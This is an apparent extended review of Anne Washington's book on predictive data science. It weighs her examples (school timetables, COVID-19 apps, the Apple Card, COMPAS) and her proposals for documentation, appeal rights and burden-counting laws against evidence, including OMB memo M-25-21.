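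The plan that failed would have changed school start times. One bus can serve several schools if they start at different times, so a district can save money by spreading start times across the morning. The researchers built a model that let officials weigh this saving against other aims, such as letting teenagers start later, as doctors recommend. In December 2017 the district announced new hours for most of its schools. Many young children would have started at 7:15, their parents protested, and the district withdrew the plan within weeks.

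Washington's point holds for the school start times. A timetable can be optimal for the aims that officials put into a model and still be intolerable to the families who must follow it. However, the example has little to do with prediction, and the routing changes show that mathematics can alter a public service without much controversy. It is also unclear whether dropping the plan served the public interest, since it kept early starts for many teenagers. But the parents, unlike the people Robodebt targeted, had a chance to see the decision and object before it took effect.

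### COVID-19 apps

The claim that COVID-19 phone apps "did not reduce the spread of the virus" is wrong as a general statement. The app used in England and Wales estimated a person's risk of infection from how close their phone had been to an infected user's phone and for how long, and sent people at high risk instructions to isolate. In *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app*, Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021) studied the app's first three months, when about 28 percent of the population used it regularly.

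They estimated the app's effect in two ways. A model based on the number of warnings, the share of warned people who turned out to be infected and the likely rate of isolation gave about 284,000 cases averted. A comparison of similar neighbouring areas with different rates of app use gave about 594,000, though that figure could include the effects of other differences between areas, such as how cautious residents were. Both estimates are well above zero. Kendall and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales throughout its first year*, estimated that the app averted about a million cases and 9,600 deaths over the year. Their estimate also depends on assumptions about how people behaved after a warning, and their range for cases was 450,000 to 1.4 million.

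Some apps did fail. When Australia shut down its COVIDSafe app in 2022, health minister Mark Butler said it had found only two infected people whom human contact tracers had missed.

Washington uses the apps to argue that good mathematics has no force of its own in society. She is partly right, because a warning prevents nothing unless people have installed the app, can get a test and can afford to stay at home. But the results from England and Wales count against the full claim, because the predictions seem to have saved thousands of lives where enough people cooperated.

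### Apple Card

Washington writes that Apple gave high credit limits "only to husbands and not wives", and that several well-known couples complained. One complaint came from the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson, who wrote on Twitter in November 2019 that his limit was twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. New York's Department of Financial Services opened an investigation into Goldman Sachs, which issued the Apple Card and set the limits.

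In its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the department found no unlawful discrimination against women. It examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants in New York and found that men and women with similar credit records generally got similar results. Spouses who share their finances can still have very different credit records, for instance if one has only used cards in the other's name. The department did criticise the bank's customer service and its failure to explain decisions clearly.

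So the example doesn't show what Washington says it shows. She also draws a more modest lesson, that faulty predictive systems lead the public to doubt the organisations behind them. The investigation suggests that a lawful system can also cause this doubt if nobody can explain its results to the customer. It also leaves open a question she raises at the compare stage. Under fair-lending law, the test is whether a bank treats people with similar credit records alike, but a wife may have a thin record because her husband's name was on the accounts.

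The bank could tell the regulator which factors, such as a low credit score or existing debts, had produced each decision the regulator reviewed. Washington recommends this kind of traceability, and here it helped to clear the organisation that had made the prediction.

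## What does the book ask of data scientists and of lawmakers?

Washington asks data scientists to explain their choices to people who can challenge them, though she acknowledges that employers control many of those choices. She asks lawmakers to make organisations count the work that their mistakes create for the public.

### Duties without much power

Data scientists constantly drop records, draw categories and set cut-offs. Washington notes that the profession has few standards for documenting such decisions. Suppose a team building a tenant score deletes the records of all past tenants whose income is missing. People outside the team would know to ask about this only if the team documented it. A housing adviser who read the documentation might then point out that many of those tenants earned cash, so the score is a poor guide to people like them.

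Washington also wants teams to justify choosing their priorities over the alternatives, and to test more than the typical cases. If people with two surnames make up 2 percent of applicants and an identity check wrongly rejects them all, the check can still be right 98 percent of the time. A team can test for this only if someone thinks of people with two surnames, which is a practical reason for her advice to work with other disciplines and with the people a system affects.

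A manager can overrule nearly all of this. An employee can write down why the team chose a cut-off, but the employer decides whether outsiders may read it and whether to spend another month testing rare cases. *AI's Wide Open* (Rhue and Washington, 2020) therefore holds managers responsible for "premature" systems, which pass internal tests but fail in ordinary use. Its main example is Boeing's 737 Max. It also calls for regulators to examine the decision to release such a system as well as its code.

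### Ethics codes written for customers

An employee who wants to object could at least cite a professional code of ethics. *Whose Side are Ethics Codes On?* (2020), which Washington wrote with the media scholar Rachel Kuo before the book, examines what such codes offer. It covers 15 codes on data and AI, five from companies (including Google, Microsoft and IBM) and ten from associations. A team of researchers labelled the themes in each code, and Washington and Kuo also counted how often words appeared in the full text of 43,771 words.

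The words "consumer", "customer" and "client" appeared 122 times in the corporate codes and 27 times in the associations' codes. The two sets were of similar length, so the companies used these words about five times as often. Yet both sets used words for people in general at nearly the same rate, roughly 77 per thousand words. Washington and Kuo conclude that the codes promise to benefit society but then describe duties to a customer base.

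The counts only partly support this. The data broker Acxiom used "consumer" more than any other author, so it alone may account for much of the gap. A word count also can't show how a company treats people.

Washington and Kuo compared the codes with 30 hour-long interviews with community organisers, who worked on issues such as policing and immigration. One interviewee, who campaigned against caste oppression, described how Twitter's chief executive met Dalit activists about their safety and was photographed holding a poster they had designed. After other users attacked the company over the photograph, its head of legal apologised to those the picture had offended. The campaigner thought Twitter had sided with the people harassing her community. Another organiser joined a Twitter discussion about sexism, and strangers then posted her phone number and workplace online.

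As users of the platforms, these organisers were customers too, but a promise to treat all users alike did little for those who faced more abuse. Washington and Kuo call this unequal exposure to harm from data technology "digital differential vulnerability". Some groups are less able to avoid a system, and being included in it can also make them worse off. Washington and Kuo selected remarks relevant to their theme from interviews for a separate long-term project. These remarks illustrate the idea well but can't show how common the problem is.

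The most useful recommendation in Washington and Kuo's study is that professional associations explain how a person's position affects what they can be expected to do. Some codes seemed to be written for consultants who could turn down a job, but many technologists work for an organisation that has the final say. Washington and Kuo also praise the Safe Face Pledge on facial analysis because it is a commitment for organisations to make.

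Ben Green doubts that better codes would be enough. In *Data Science as Political Action* (2018), he argues that ethics codes rarely come with any means of enforcement, and he cites a small experiment in which showing software engineers a leading code did not change their behaviour. Companies can also use talk of ethics to fend off regulation. His deeper objection is that people disagree about which outcomes are good, and a profession can't settle that disagreement for everyone else. He thinks it has to be addressed through politics, by which he means the collective processes that distribute rights, status and resources. For example, a risk score could be perfectly accurate and still make an unjust prison system look respectable.

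Washington already agrees with much of this. She wants society to treat prediction as a policy decision, and she and Kuo advise technologists to ask whether a goal belongs in an existing political process before they build anything. Green goes further and asks data scientists to see themselves as political actors and, eventually, to work with communities in movements for social justice. But he too mostly addresses data scientists, and an employer that won't give them a month for testing is unlikely to let them work with a movement on company time.

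### Arguing with a risk score

People outside the organisation also need a way to object. Washington's fourth chapter is called "Data Science Reasoning", a phrase she had used by 2017, in a talk at Data & Society about the lack of a common language between technologists and policymakers. In *How to Argue with an Algorithm* (2017), she uses it for arguments that challenge a prediction on the basis of how the technology works. Her test case is COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime.

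Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee an officer and to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision, mentioning his COMPAS score among other reasons. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not check the score's accuracy because its formula was a trade secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It reasoned that he had seen the score and could verify the 21 questions and answers attached to it, such as the statement that police had arrested him 12 times.

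Washington objects that correct data can still go into a bad calculation. Loomis could confirm the 12 arrests but could not find out how much they counted. He also could not learn much about the people the tool compared him with. A defence expert witness said the sentencing court did not know whether they came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The Supreme Court's opinion describes a national sample that nobody had yet checked against Wisconsin's population.

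Washington thinks a defendant must be able to ask why the tool put them in a certain group and what determined their rank within it. In her slides for a 2018 Silicon Flatirons conference, she adds that the court has an advantage because it sees many defendants' scores, while the defence sees only one. If Loomis had learned that people with similar records usually scored lower (an invented example), he could have argued that something was wrong without seeing the formula.

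The public dispute over COMPAS gives some support to this. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica analysed defendants in Broward County, Florida, and reported that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk far more often than white ones. Its maker disputed the analysis. ProPublica had published its data, so outsiders could argue in detail about a formula they had never seen. By the end of 2017 nearly 230 publications had cited the data or the main articles in the dispute. Researchers showed that a score generally can't meet several reasonable definitions of fairness at once, so the dispute could not be settled by calculation.

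Washington also wants the defence to ask why the agency bought the tool. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS in 2012 for its own officers, and stated in its instructions that the scores were not meant to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. According to the tool's handbook, COMPAS predicted the behaviour of groups. It could rate a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest as a high risk for violence even if that person had never committed a violent offence. These facts would help a defence lawyer more than most of the source code would.

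The court took some of them seriously. It ruled that a score could not be the deciding factor in a sentence, and it required written warnings to judges about the secret formula, the lack of a Wisconsin study, possible racial disparities and the need to keep the tool up to date. But a judge who is warned that a score may be wrong still doesn't know which way to adjust it. Asking Washington's questions might have provided that information. It might not have helped Loomis, since the trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without the score.

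Agencies often can't answer such questions. Ellen Goodman, who spoke on the same panel as Washington in 2018, presented the results of 43 public records requests about six predictive programs, sent to agencies in 23 states. Twenty-five agencies had no relevant documents or provided none, and only one supplied everything but the code. Some cited their suppliers' trade secrets, and many had never obtained the records. Goodman proposed that purchase contracts require documentation, which would help a future defendant more than a lawyer's request years later.

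### A law that counts the public's time

Washington deals with lawmakers mainly in her sixth chapter, "Show Us Your Work or Someone Gets Hurt". She argues that measures of efficiency should include administrative burden, which is the time, expense and stress of dealing with an organisation. An automated system can look efficient because the people affected by its errors do the work of correcting them. She suggests a version of the US Paperwork Reduction Act for algorithms, which would track public feedback so that regulators and advocates could check claims of efficiency.

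A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. A benefits agency checks 100,000 claims a year. Staff spend half an hour on each and cost $40 an hour, so checking costs $2 million. The agency buys a program to do this for $400,000 and announces a saving of $1.6 million. But the program wrongly flags 5 percent of the claims. Staff need three hours to correct each of these 5,000 mistakes, which costs $600,000 and reduces the saving to $1 million. Each wrongly flagged claimant also spends 12 hours making phone calls and finding documents. If their time is valued at $20 an hour, that adds $1.2 million in costs and turns the saving into a loss of $200,000.

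A fair comparison would also count the mistakes staff made before the program. If they had wrongly flagged 2 percent of claims, at the same cost per mistake, the old system would have cost $2.72 million. The program, at $2.2 million, would then save $520,000 after all. But it would also wrongly flag 3,000 more people a year, and the total doesn't show whether that is acceptable. Valuing time by hourly wages also puts a lower dollar cost on wasting poor people's time. A law could avoid this by requiring agencies to report the hours lost alongside any dollar figure.

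The existing Act is a discouraging model in some ways. Passed in 1980 and rewritten in 1995, it applies when a federal agency wants to collect the same information from ten or more people or organisations. The agency must invite public comments for 60 days, then submit its plan to the White House budget office and invite comments for at least another 30. Approval lasts at most three years. Alexander Mechanick writes in *How to fix the Paperwork Reduction Act* (2025), a study for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that the process takes about nine months on average. Some agencies give up on collecting useful information as a result. The comments rarely justify the wait, since two studies found that only about 7 to 9 percent of proposals received any.

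An algorithm law that copied this procedure could do harm, because software needs frequent correction and an agency facing nine months of review might leave a known fault in place. Current practice under the Act partly addresses this problem, since agencies don't need new approval for small changes that add no burden.

The shortage of comments should be less of a problem, because someone who has just lost a benefit has a strong reason to complain, while few people read official notices about forms they may never fill in. Mechanick wants agencies to replace much of the formal comment process with continuous feedback from users, which is close to what Washington proposes. He also credits the budget office's reviewers with large improvements in a minority of cases. For example, they noticed that 95 percent of the inspection reports truck drivers had to file recorded no defects, and the agency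 then stopped requiring those reports.

Complaints are a seriously flawed measure, however. Mechanick notes that administrative burdens often discourage the neediest people most. If an appeals process is bad enough, people will give up, and the agency will appear efficient because it records few appeals. A law would therefore need to make agencies recheck a random sample of decisions, including uncontested ones. Feedback also arrives after the harm, whereas Washington's case for traceability depends on preventing it. The sensible compromise is probably a short trial before full release, with permission to continue only if the measured burden stays low.

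### The rules federal agencies have now

The book cites the AI Bill of Rights, which the Biden White House published in October 2022, as an American attempt to set limits. Its five principles included notice, explanation and access to a human alternative, but it was not binding and Congress never made it law. It disappeared from the White House website when the administration changed in January 2025.

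In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which governs federal agencies' own use of AI. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" uses, where a system's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put minimum safeguards in place for these uses or stop them. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard, for instance if it would unacceptably impede critical operations, but the agency must normally publish a summary of the reasons.

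The safeguards overlap with several of Washington's requests. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, they include testing before release, monitoring for harm, a consistent appeals process and a way for users to give feedback. None of the safeguards it lists requires an agency to add up the hours people spend on appeals. The memorandum is even weaker on traceability, because it only encourages agencies, "where practicable", to document where the data behind the AI they buy came from.

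Compliance was uneven when the deadline passed on April 3, 2026. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required information for 90 high-impact uses and withdrawn four others from active use. The State Department listed no appeals process for either of its two high-impact uses. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses as not high-impact, which freed them from the safeguards. The change may have been reasonable, since both were general office assistants, but it shows that the safeguards depend on how a use is labeled. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither posted updated lists nor answered FedScoop's questions.

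The definition also omits tools that influence a decision without being a "principal basis" for it, much as COMPAS may inform a sentence in Wisconsin without deciding it. The memorandum doesn't apply to state courts or private insurers, and a later administration can replace it without Congress's approval. It replaced a 2024 Biden memorandum, although an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that it kept many of the same safeguards.

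### Prediction outside the market

In her last chapter, Washington compares data science outside large organisations to the public library, which exists alongside commercial publishers and serves readers who may never buy a book. She calls this kind of work "nonmarket or even deviant data science". There seems to be some demand for it, since organisers told Washington and Kuo that they distrusted Google and Facebook but had no real alternative. One was thinking about how to build a platform without investors' money.

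The analogy works best for predictions that people look up themselves. For example, a public service might estimate how likely a landlord is to return a deposit, and tenants could consult it like a reference book. The service would not stop the landlord from buying tenant scores, just as a library doesn't stop a publisher from selling bad books, but it could employ people to check those scores and give tenants a second opinion.

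Someone would have to pay for the data, computers and staff. Local taxes fund most public libraries, but Washington herself says governments have partisan and financial aims that shape the predictions they pay for. Membership fees would exclude many of the people she most wants to serve. Donors favour particular causes and can stop giving. Libraries have long faced such pressures, partly because librarians have professional norms against letting funders choose what people read. Data science would need similar norms and a budget that didn't depend on pleasing one funder.

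ProPublica's work on COMPAS is a modest example of how this can begin. The nonprofit newsroom, funded largely by donations, obtained public records, tested a commercial prediction and released the data for free. It was checking someone else's predictions, which costs far less than running a service that makes them.
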